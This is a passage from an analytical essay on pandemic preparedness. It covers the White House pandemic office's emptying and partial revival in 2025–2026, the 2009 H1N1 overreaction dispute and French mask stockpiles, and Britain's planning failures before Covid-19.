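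Biden's administration opened the office on 21 July 2023, half a year after Congress told it to, as KFF Health News' *White House Opens Permanent Pandemic Preparedness Office* noted. OPPR took over the work of the White House teams for Covid-19 and mpox. Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, became its first director on 7 August, according to AHA's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023).

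A former co-leader of the office described its work in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. Its staff led the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus and avian influenza, mapped government spending on vaccines, drugs and tests to find gaps, and wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Trump inherited six staff members when he returned to office in January 2025, and all six were gone by the end of June.

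The NSC's biosecurity directorate emptied soon afterwards. Its senior director, Gerald Parker, resigned in July. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* described Parker as the appointed head of OPPR, and several outlets had reported the appointment, but the former co-leader wrote that it never took effect. The co-leader's account is more specific and comes from someone who knew the office, so OPPR probably had no director between January 2025 and July 2026.

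Published counts of the staff differ because they cover different groups:

- At its height OPPR had 15 employees according to NOTUS, and a team of more than 20 experts according to its former co-leader. The larger figure may include people on loan from other agencies, who often work in White House offices without being employed by them.
- Three former officials told the *Washington Post* that about 30 people worked on biological security at the White House at the end of Biden's term. That figure, relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, probably includes NSC staff, though the newspaper's summary is unclear about whether it also includes OPPR.
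- In July 2026 SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) gave OPPR two employees. NOTUS counted one there and one biosecurity specialist at the NSC. Since NOTUS named both people and their posts, its count is the better one for OPPR alone.

The employee at OPPR was Sara Brenner, a doctor and former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whom the administration appointed in early July 2026. The Jerusalem Post dated the reopening to the spring, but July fits better with a request for records about the office that the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) filed on 16 July, which called the appointment recent. By then the government was dealing with a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship and an Ebola epidemic in Congo on course to become the largest ever recorded. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on Ebola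 in 2014, returned to the NSC at about the same time.

The White House disputed that it had stopped preparing for pandemics. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions". Brenner was on loan from the health department to help with the current outbreaks. The White House's defence resembles Morrison's defence of the 2018 merger, and the arrangement resembles Obama's 2009 decision to divide the work among several teams. The defence is weaker this time because the specialists stayed at the White House in 2018 but left in 2025.

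Some of the work appears to have stalled. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days. More than a year later, the White House science office had not published them. A former official blamed staff turnover at the NSC and the science office, but disagreement over what the rules should say could also explain the delay, so it is at most suggestive evidence that turnover stalled the work. OPPR's playbook went to the NSC when the office emptied. A former official thought the administration had gone back to it but did not know how closely anyone was following it.

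The law kept the office in existence on paper, so the administration could restaff it in 2026 without asking Congress for anything. Critics could also point to a legal duty that Trump was neglecting, which Bolton's critics could not do in 2018. But Congress had capped the staff at 25 without setting a minimum, and it left the choice of director to the president, who could leave the post vacant. Because the office still existed on paper, Peters and Hogwood's count of federal organisations would have recorded no closure in 2025.

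### November and December 2026

In mid-November 2026, *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list compiled by the health policy research group KFF, still named Brenner as OPPR's director and showed the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. On 30 November, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that Brenner would become acting commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration.

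At the start of December it was unclear whether Brenner would keep both jobs, because neither CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* nor CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* mentioned the pandemic office. An acting commissioner can typically serve for 210 days, and CBS News thought the Senate was unlikely to confirm a permanent one, so Brenner may be busy at the FDA for many months. She may have gained colleagues at OPPR since NOTUS's July count, but if she was still its only employee, the office would have either a part-time director or no staff.

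### Why the office is easy to close

Saving money explains little of this history, because a team of 15 or 20 people costs almost nothing by the standards of the federal budget. Closing the office also carries little political risk. When the government shuts a military base, the people who lose their jobs and the businesses that served them know whom to blame. The pandemic office has a few dozen employees at most, who can find other work, and it pays no benefits to the public. In 2018 the people who objected were mostly former officials, health experts and members of Congress, who understood what the office did but had few votes to offer.

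A president can also expect to avoid the worst consequences. Think Global Health cited an estimate of more than a 1 in 4 chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 within ten years, but at that rate most four-year terms would still pass without one. Smaller outbreaks are far more common, and they seem to have prompted OPPR's return after about a year. But an office revived in response to an outbreak has to start work in the middle of an emergency.

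The role of rivalry between presidents is less clear. CSIS called the 2018 decision "a slap at Obama's legacy" and part of Bolton's effort to consolidate power and settle scores. Bernard, who had seen two administrations close the office, suspected indifference. He bet that Bolton "didn't even know about it" and said that national security officials of both parties are taught about wars and weapons but very little about disease. Trump had kept Obama's directorate for more than a year before Bolton arrived, which suggests that its origin alone was not enough to condemn it. An office linked to a predecessor may simply lack a defender, because the new president did not create it and will get little credit for keeping it, and the officials who know why it exists have often left with the old administration.

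Former officials can bring some of their knowledge back with them. Ridge brought back Bernard in 2001, and Idowu returned in 2026 with experience of an earlier Ebola epidemic. But such people need somewhere to work between their periods at the White House, and Idowu worked at the CDC. American Oversight noted in July 2026 that the administration had also cut staff at the federal health agencies, which makes it harder to find experienced people when a president wants to restore the office.

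## The 2009 influenza pandemic and the charge of overreaction

Preparedness can lose support after a government visibly uses it against a threat that turns out milder than feared. Critics in Europe said this happened in the 2009 influenza pandemic. France bought far more vaccine than it used that year, and later let most of its face mask stockpile run down.

### What officials knew in June 2009

Laboratories identified a new strain of H1N1 influenza, soon nicknamed swine flu, in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. On the World Health Organization's (WHO) six-phase alert scale, phase 6, a pandemic, meant that a virus was spreading through communities in at least two of WHO's world regions, regardless of severity. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report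 of a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared phase 6 on 11 June. CIDRAP's *WHO declares pandemic of novel H1N1 virus* (2009) reported growing signs of community spread in Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom by then.

Chan said that evening that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients had mild symptoms. Cases in Mexican hospitals were more worrying. Of 899 patients admitted between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those died. The virus disproportionately affected young people, whereas ordinary influenza mostly kills the old. But nobody knew how many Mexicans had caught the virus and recovered at home, so nobody could tell from the hospital figures how dangerous an infection was. The study containing these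 figures came out only in October 2009, so officials in June were working from patchier reports of the same outbreak.

Officials had spent years preparing for a worse pandemic than the one in 2009. Their plans mostly concerned H5N1 avian influenza, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. A former national security official told the French National Assembly in 2020 that French planners had considered up to 20 million cases and 210,000 deaths.

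Governments had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the new virus was, because the first doses took about five months to arrive. Several European countries had already signed contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic, which *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) called "sleeping contracts". A declaration about where the virus was spreading could therefore oblige a government to buy vaccine. Some countries also expected each person to need two doses. France ordered 94 million doses, enough to give two each to 47 million people, or nearly three quarters of its population. Poland refused the manufacturers' terms, which would have made the government liable for side effects and set a price up to two or three times that of seasonal vaccine.

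### How many people died

By the end of August 2010, countries had reported 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths from the pandemic to WHO. The alarm looked absurd beside common estimates of hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from ordinary influenza, but *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (2010) argued that the two numbers were not comparable. Researchers estimate the toll of past pandemics from the rise in all deaths while the virus is circulating, which includes many more deaths than a count of positive tests.

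A laboratory can confirm an influenza death only if someone takes a sample while the virus is still detectable. Many patients die later of bacterial pneumonia, or of a heart attack that influenza set off, and their death certificates may not mention influenza.

Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2013), in *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, estimated the uncounted deaths in two steps. They first used death records from 20 countries to measure how closely deaths tracked laboratory detections of H1N1, after adjusting for season and longer trends. They then projected the results to the rest of the world, using indicators such as income, age structure and the number of doctors. An earlier study, which CDC (2012) announced, instead used estimates of how many people fell ill and what share of them died, with an adjustment for poorer countries.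 Its central estimate was about 284,000 deaths, some 15 times the confirmed number, according to CIDRAP's *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012).

| What the figure covers | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-confirmed deaths reported to WHO | To August 2010 | 18,449 |
| Respiratory deaths, modelled by Simonsen and colleagues | April to December 2009 | 123,000–203,000 |
| Respiratory and cardiovascular deaths, modelled by the CDC team | First 12 months | 151,700–575,400 |
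| Respiratory deaths from ordinary influenza, modelled by Simonsen and colleagues | Average season before 2009 | 148,000–249,000 |

The gap between estimated and confirmed deaths was much smaller in Canada. *Estimating Influenza Deaths in Canada, 1992–2009* put the toll at about 740, compared with 428 confirmed deaths. Much of the worldwide gap therefore probably comes from countries that test fewer patients.

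The pandemic seems to have killed about as many people as an ordinary influenza season, but its victims were much younger. Simonsen and colleagues estimated that 62 to 85 per cent of those who died were under 65, compared with 19 per cent in a typical season. The CDC team calculated that each death meant, on average, three times as many years of life lost as a death in a typical season.

The death toll also varied greatly between countries. France, Germany and Spain averaged about 0.3 respiratory deaths per 100,000 people, while Argentina and Mexico had about 5. Europeans who thought WHO had exaggerated the danger were judging it from one of the least affected parts of the world.

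### The accusation and the reply

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor, introduced a motion called "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of members from 47 national parliaments. The Assembly asked Paul Flynn, a British member, to investigate. In June 2010 Flynn accused WHO and European governments of wasting large sums of public money, distorting health priorities and causing unjustified fear. The Assembly endorsed this criticism in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). The vote was 60 to 1 with one abstention, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010).

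Part of the dispute concerned how WHO's website described influenza pandemics. Until early May 2009, it said that they caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but the new text said that they could be mild or severe. Wodarg argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold. WHO replied that the basic definition had never changed, and a spokeswoman called the old wording an error.

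Fineberg's committee agreed with WHO that the official definition had depended only on spread. If so, Wodarg was wrong to think that WHO had to change the wording before it could declare a pandemic. But the committee also criticised WHO for changing the page without notice and for being reluctant to admit that it had helped cause the confusion. Flynn had good reason to complain about this, since anyone who had read the old page would have taken "pandemic" to mean a catastrophe.

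Flynn also suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO's advice. He cited a JP Morgan estimate that manufacturers would make $7 billion to $10 billion from the vaccines. Until August 2010, WHO kept secret the names of the experts on the Emergency Committee that advised Chan on the declaration. It then disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, and that it had considered none serious enough to exclude anyone. The *British Medical Journal* had already reported that experts who helped write earlier WHO guidance on influenza had done paid work for drug companies.

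The review committee read internal documents and interviewed WHO's staff, its advisers and company representatives. It found no evidence that companies had influenced the decisions or tried to. It also found that WHO had delayed declaring phase 6 until community spread in several regions was undeniable, which is evidence against a plot to trigger vaccine contracts. But experts who often work with vaccine makers may still think too readily of vaccines, and interviews and documents would be unlikely to reveal that bias.

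WHO had set up the review itself, and Flynn objected that the reviewers included John Mackenzie, chair of the Emergency Committee whose advice they had to judge. Mackenzie resigned from the review before it finished. Flynn was happier with the choice of Fineberg, who had warned in 1978 that expert panels tend towards "group think". His warning followed an American vaccination campaign against a swine influenza that never spread widely.

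The committee also warned more broadly that the world remained badly prepared for a severe pandemic. Only 58 per cent of the countries that answered a WHO questionnaire had national plans to build the basic capacities that international rules required. The committee proposed an emergency fund of at least $100 million. Five years after the pandemic, Fineberg knew of no steps towards creating one, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*. WHO set up such a fund only after the West African Ebola epidemic.

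### Judging the decision

Chan was right to declare a pandemic under WHO's rules, because the virus was clearly spreading in several regions. China, Britain, Japan and a dozen other countries had urged caution because they feared the word "pandemic" would cause panic. They were really objecting to the rules, and the reviewers partly agreed with them when they recommended that WHO also measure how severe an outbreak is.

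The vaccine orders are harder to judge. France eventually spent €365 million on vaccine. Suppose officials had put the chance of the 210,000-death scenario at 1 per cent and had expected vaccine to prevent half of those deaths. They would then have expected to save 1,050 lives (0.01 × 0.5 × 210,000), at a cost of about €350,000 each. Rich countries often spend more than that to save a life. If the vaccine arrived so late that it prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the cost would rise to about €1.7 million per life. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the value of the order depended as much on how quickly the vaccine would arrive as on how dangerous the virus was.

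Governments also had to choose before they had the evidence. In August 2009 the US president's science advisers still described a plausible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the actual number of deaths. Keiji Fukuda, Chan's adviser on the pandemic, said he would rather see a moderate pandemic with ample vaccine than a severe one with too little.

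A better criticism is that WHO and governments were slow to change course. Data from New Zealand's winter (June to August) pointed to a mild pandemic. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said it had failed to recognise such signs from the southern hemisphere. Governments could also have negotiated the right to cancel orders from the start, instead of asking for it once they had surplus vaccine.

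Judged by its result, the spending looks poor. Simonsen and colleagues judged that the vaccine came too late to affect deaths in 2009, so the vaccination campaigns did not cause the mild outcome. Chan credited "pure good luck", including that the virus had not mutated into a deadlier form. Poland had not placed large vaccine orders like France's, and the model showed no statistically clear rise in deaths across all ages in either country. But Poland's choice was a gamble, because if the virus had been severe, its government would have been looking for vaccine after other countries had reserved most of the supply.

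### French vaccines and French masks

France cancelled 50 million of the 94 million vaccine doses it had ordered and sold some of the rest abroad. By March 2010 only 5.7 million people, about 9 per cent of the population, had been vaccinated, at a cost of roughly €64 per person. Another 25 million doses were due to expire by the end of the year. France had recorded 312 deaths from the pandemic. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister, became the main target of criticism. Opponents accused her of wasting public money, and both houses of parliament opened inquiries.

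The masks came from an earlier programme. There were several warnings from 2005 onwards that France was unprepared for a pandemic, and Xavier Bertrand, then health minister, asked for a stock of masks, as the French National Assembly heard in 2020. The state bought surgical masks, which mainly catch the wearer's own droplets, and FFP2 masks, which fit tightly and filter the air the wearer breathes in.

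| Date | Surgical masks | FFP2 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.6 billion | 600 million |
| 2011 | No figure | 700 million |
| May 2016 | 750 million | 700,000 |
| 2017 | 714 million | No figure |
| Autumn 2018 | 99 million | No figure |
| March 2020 | 117 million | No figure |

These figures come from several parliamentary documents and do not match perfectly. The 2009 numbers in a French Senate proposal add up to 2.2 billion, while the Senate's full inquiry put the total at almost 2 billion. Either way, there was a clear decline by March 2020, when the state had fewer than two surgical masks per resident.

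Much of the fall in the stock of surgical masks was due to age. The official who took over the stock in 2016 told the French National Assembly that the state had bought most of the masks between 2005 and 2009, and some as early as 2002. In 2018 the public health agency declared 613 million of them non-compliant, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Covid-19 : les sénateurs blâment l'impréparation du gouvernement*. The masks would have aged regardless of what happened in 2009, but the government could have replaced them.

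The FFP2 masks disappeared because the national security secretariat made hospitals and companies responsible for protecting their own staff, which left the state's stock for the general population. This division of labour could have been sensible if somebody had made sure that hospitals and companies bought the masks. The French Senate said that the state had deliberately let its FFP2 stock run down, based on a questionable reading of expert advice from 2011.

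The government also gave up the idea of a large reserve of surgical masks. Jean-Paul Stahl, a professor of infectious diseases, advised the public health agency in a 2018 report that France needed a stock of one billion. Jérôme Salomon, the director-general of health, no longer wanted a "dormant" stock. Senators published emails about the report that were sent before its wording changed from "stock" to "need", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Sénat cible la gestion pré-Covid de Jérôme Salomon*. In October 2018 Salomon ordered 50 million masks, fewer than the roughly 59 million that would expire by the end of 2019.

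The Senate blamed the shortage directly on Salomon's decision not to renew the stock, and also on choices made earlier in the decade. The agency's former head thought another reason was that many of the people involved did not believe masks were useful for the general public, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*. The French National Assembly found that the plan for a smaller "buffer" stock had taken too little account of a break in supply. In a pandemic, many countries would be trying to buy masks at once.

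The attacks on Bachelot may have made these cuts easier. Officials who had seen them had more reason to fear buying too much than buying too little, since a shortage would matter only if another pandemic came. But the timing fits only in part, because the state still had 700 million FFP2 masks in 2011, after the scandal, and kept about 750 million surgical masks until 2017. There is much more direct evidence that expiry, the transfer to employers and doubts about masks led to the cuts than that any lesson from 2009 did. None of these reasons meant that the risk of a pandemic had fallen.

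### The American respirators

The United States also ran short of masks, but without a similar scandal. Americans complained in 2009 mainly that the vaccine was late. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, released about 85 million N95 respirators (the American counterpart of FFP2 masks), and the government did not replace most of them. In early March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s. The health department estimated that the country could need up to 3.5 billion in a year of severe pandemic.

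ProPublica (2020), in *How Tea Party Budget Battles Left the National Emergency Medical Stockpile Unprepared for Coronavirus*, attributed the failure to replace the respirators partly to spending limits that Congress imposed from 2011. Stockpile managers also gave priority to drugs for threats such as anthrax and smallpox. The respirators had gone to health workers who needed them, so the shelves could have stayed empty even if nobody regarded 2009 as a false alarm. This is another reason to doubt that the scandal in France was the main cause of the French shortage.

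### Do false alarms dull later responses?

The best evidence for alarm fatigue comes from tornadoes. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies by place and year. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to test whether people respond less after many false alarms. They compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for factors such as a tornado's strength and the number of people in its path. Where the recent share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

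Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for reasons the model did not include. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, likewise found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether coastal residents left home before a hurricane. But people may misreport how they behave in an emergency, so the casualty figures are still useful evidence. Together, the studies make a modest effect of false alarms plausible, and it probably varies from place to place.

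Research on tornado warnings is less informative about pandemics. A household may hear several tornado warnings a year and can shelter within minutes with almost no disruption, whereas WHO declares an influenza pandemic a few times a century and the response depends on what governments have already bought. A minister may hesitate because of what happened to a predecessor, even if the public would still listen to a warning. If a warning includes a date, as some forecasts about AI do, critics also have an obvious time to call it false.

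People can also mistake a success for a false alarm, as they may have done with the Year 2000 computer problem. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had done much less and also had few failures. This comparison is better evidence of overreaction than the lack of failures alone, but countries with fewer computers had less to repair and benefited from software that companies had corrected elsewhere. The repairs also missed some faults. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The danger was therefore real, although one such failure doesn't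 show how much of the repair money was well spent.

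## British pandemic planning before Covid-19: lost memory and diverted staff

Before Covid-19, Britain had written plans for a pandemic, rehearsed them many times and earned a good reputation abroad for both. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a comparison of 195 countries by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit, ranked it second. But Baroness Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had been "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency. The report covers the years before the virus arrived.

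The index relied on public documents, so a country could score well for having a plan whether or not the plan would work. It ranked the United States first, although the country had never replaced most of the respirators it used in 2009. Hallett thought that anyone who praised British readiness should have asked "prepared for what?" The answer would have been that Britain was ready to carry out its 2011 influenza strategy.

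### A strategy that nobody revised

The Department of Health published that strategy after a review of the 2009 pandemic. Planners assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, up to 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In a country of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths. They aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths over 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three. They did not expect to prevent most of these deaths, because they thought nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. They had no plan for suppressing an outbreak and had not worked out when a lockdown might be justified.

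Nobody updated the strategy before Covid-19, so it contained nothing learned from the West African Ebola epidemic, the coronavirus disease MERS or any later exercise. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, could not recall anyone advising him that it needed updating.

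Inattention explains this lapse better than money or staff turnover. Revising a document costs little, and Hunt held his post for almost six years. But there was no formal system for reviewing the strategy, and no minister checked whether anyone had reviewed it. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the inquiry that such documents should carry an expiry date. That would have forced a review, but to correct the strategy, the reviewers would still have had to question the belief that spread was unstoppable.

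### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. The three-day exercise simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. It showed that British plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals, social care and mortuary services could not expand enough and that officials relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans.

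The following February, Prime Minister Theresa May told a ministerial committee on emergencies that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee wanted officials to study whether non-essential workers should stay at home, plan for different kinds of pandemic and consider more radical ways of slowing transmission. Hallett noted that nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main finding. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board was supposed to carry out the work, but its April 2017 plan omitted all three requests.

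The board did complete some work, including a draft influenza bill that gave the government a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But according to evidence at the inquiry's hearings, officials had fully carried out only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Carrying out all 22 would still have left a serious gap, because the exercise began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic and nobody practised stopping the virus when it first arrived.

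A shortage of staff slowed the board. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that coordinates emergency planning, warned of "notable resource pressures" at the health department. By April 2018 the work was about a year late. Lack of staff is a less convincing reason for leaving the committee's three requests out of the plan altogether, since listing them would have taken almost no work.

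Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, said he had been reassured to hear about the board because he took it to mean that people were doing the work. The board did not meet for a year after November 2018.

### The ministerial committee and Operation Yellowhammer

The committee that had asked for the work did not meet after February 2017. David Cameron had created it as prime minister and put Oliver Letwin, a senior minister he listened to, in charge. Both men left office in July 2016. The government formally dropped the committee in July 2019, which left no group of ministers overseeing emergency preparation across departments.

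The committee cost almost nothing to run, so money can't explain its loss. The departure of the two ministers who had backed it is a better explanation. The White House pandemic office similarly tended to close when its founder's party lost power. However, May knew about the danger herself. She had taken part in the committee's last meeting and had described the risk in strong terms, but she gave her attention to other things.

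The largest of those was Brexit. From 2018, Hammond's secretariat coordinated Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for the disruption that might follow if Britain left the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that the secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time staff to prepare for a possible no-deal exit. Departments also paused or postponed some of their pandemic work.

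The secretariat kept its budget and staff, but ministers had assigned those staff to a more urgent job. Pandemic planning was short of people because ministers' attention was elsewhere. The choice was understandable, since a no-deal exit had a set date, whereas nobody knew when a pandemic would come. Some of the work was also useful later. Hancock told the inquiry that what officials had learned about medicine supplies while preparing for no deal kept hospitals from running out of drugs at the peak of the pandemic.

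Yellowhammer probably explains much of the year in which the readiness board did not meet, but it came too late to have started the decline. By the time of the Brexit referendum, the influenza strategy had not been revised for nearly five years. In 2017 the committee met for the last time, the board left the committee's requests out of its plan, and Hammond warned about resources. Other Brexit work was already under way by then and may have contributed.

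### How organisations forget

Researchers call the loss of institutional memory "institutional amnesia". Christopher Pollitt, in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000), suggested that governments were becoming more forgetful even as computers let them store more information. He blamed faster staff turnover, repeated reorganisation, changes in record-keeping and a fashion among managers for valuing change above experience. Alastair Stark's *Explaining institutional amnesia in government* (2019), which drew on interviews with officials, also treated constant movement of people and departments as a major cause.

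British governments repeatedly reorganised the bodies responsible for public health and resilience. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency recorded the lessons of SARS, including that the public health system could not find enough extra staff for a long outbreak. Public Health England took over the agency's work in 2013, and the government abolished that body too after Covid-19 arrived. The Welsh government moved its resilience team to a different department in 2011 and again in 2017, then reorganised it in 2021 and 2022. Staff can lose files and contacts in any such change, although Hallett did not trace any particular forgotten lesson to a reorganisation.

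Lessons were also lost because nobody was responsible for them. In February 2016 health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS in England. It produced 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. Officials never wrote the briefing paper they had promised on South Korea's MERS outbreak, and never finished comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

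Other lessons did not reach the people who could have used them. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it did not learn of Exercise Alice until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about Alice's discussion of quarantine would have changed local plans.

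Staff turnover is a weaker explanation for what happened to Cygnus, at least among senior officials, because three of them were in post both before the exercise and when Covid-19 arrived. Hammond ran the secretariat from August 2016 to August 2020, Sir Christopher Wormald had been the health department's top civil servant since May 2016, and Duncan Selbie led Public Health England from 2012 to 2020. Turnover lower down may have mattered, but the problem at the top was more a failure to prioritise Cygnus than a failure to remember it. The lessons of SARS are a better example of forgetting, because more than a decade passed between that outbreak and Covid-19.

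### Preparing for the last crisis

Memories of past outbreaks can mislead planners too. British planners remembered influenza well and assumed that plans for it would work for other respiratory diseases, an idea they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Hallett thought the mild 2009 pandemic had also given them a false sense of security.

A separate programme dealt with rare, deadly infections such as Ebola and MERS. It relied on testing, tracing contacts and isolating patients, but only on a small scale. Its four new centres for airborne diseases had two beds each, and Public Health England called a few hundred cases "large scale". Neither set of plans covered Covid-19, which required testing, tracing and isolation in a pandemic as large as the one in the influenza strategy.

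South Korea and Taiwan also prepared for their last crises, which happened to resemble Covid-19. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea added isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly increase testing. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS. If a fast-spreading influenza had arrived in 2020 instead, the British plans would have looked better and some of the South Korean and Taiwanese preparations might have been less useful.

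Bad luck only partly explains this, because Britain had once drawn the right lessons too. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the country's first SARS case, had highlighted contact tracing, quarantine, border checks and protective equipment. But Britain had only one confirmed SARS case and no deaths, so there was little to remind it of those lessons. South Korea, by contrast, had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak.

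Officials reasonably put influenza first, given what they knew. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, still told the inquiry in 2023 that influenza was the biggest predictable pathogen threat. Planning for almost nothing else was harder to defend, since the World Health Organization had listed SARS and MERS as urgent research priorities in 2017. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses fairly pointed out, and Hallett accepted, that nobody could have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19.

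After the pandemic, senior officials told the inquiry that they now wanted capabilities that would work against many diseases, such as laboratories and contact tracers, instead of a plan for each disease. Money matters more for these capabilities than it did for the unrevised strategy or the lapsed committee. Hallett accepted that a testing and tracing system ready to expand would have needed significant investment.

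### The response since 2024

Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024. Several address the failures described above, including a strategy review and a UK-wide exercise at least every three years, a public action plan after each exercise and a single online archive of reports. The government replied on time in January 2025 and broadly accepted the recommendations. But it did not agree to create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, which Hallett had called the most important recommendation (Markson, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, 2025). In April the minister responsible, Pat McFadden, told her that a review would consider how to bring in more independent scrutiny (*CDL letter to Baroness Hallett*, 2025).

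Exercise Pegasus followed that autumn, with thousands of participants from all four nations. According to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the exercise simulated the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island on three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025. The scenario corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus by using a disease other than influenza and requiring participants to try to contain it. At an earlier, smaller rehearsal, 17 local resilience forums had complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*.

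In March 2026 the government replaced the 2011 strategy. It promised about £1 billion for health protection, including larger stocks of testing supplies and services for mass testing and contact tracing, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. Government spending on Covid-19 will exceed £376 billion. If there is a 1 in 4 chance of a similar pandemic within ten years, the expected cost is about £94 billion, and the £1 billion would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by about 1.1 per cent. This assumes that later governments maintain the new capacity for the full ten years.

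The new strategy sets out improvements to be made by 2030. The UK Government acknowledged that it is not a pandemic response plan and does not specify who would do what. In 2025 officials were still writing a separate response plan, beginning with airborne diseases, according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*.

Critics doubted that the country was safer. In April 2026 Nichola Brook, a solicitor for bereaved families, said that Britain was less able to make vaccines than when the pandemic began. IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic Than Before* also cited a YouGov poll of 1,006 health service staff, in which 69 per cent were not confident that the country could deal with another pandemic. The poll did not measure the country's actual capacity to do so.

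Hallett had asked governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months. The full report on Pegasus was due in winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the exercise's three days, and had apparently not appeared by early December. Ministers could argue that the exercise was unfinished, because they had planned a further phase on recovery for 2026. The government now keeps a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, which the Cabinet Office updated in late November. If ministers keep to the three-year interval, the next national exercise will take place by autumn 2028.

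## California's mobile hospitals and Nigeria's polio centre: idle capacity and capacity in use

Emergency equipment costs money every year, even when nobody uses it, while an emergency plan costs almost nothing to keep. Idle capacity is equipment, staff or factories that go unused until a crisis. California bought a great deal of it in 2006 and stopped paying for its upkeep in 2011. Warm capacity is emergency capacity that has another use in normal times, which keeps it working. Nigeria had some in 2014, when it sent polio programme staff to stop an Ebola outbreak in Lagos.

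### What California bought

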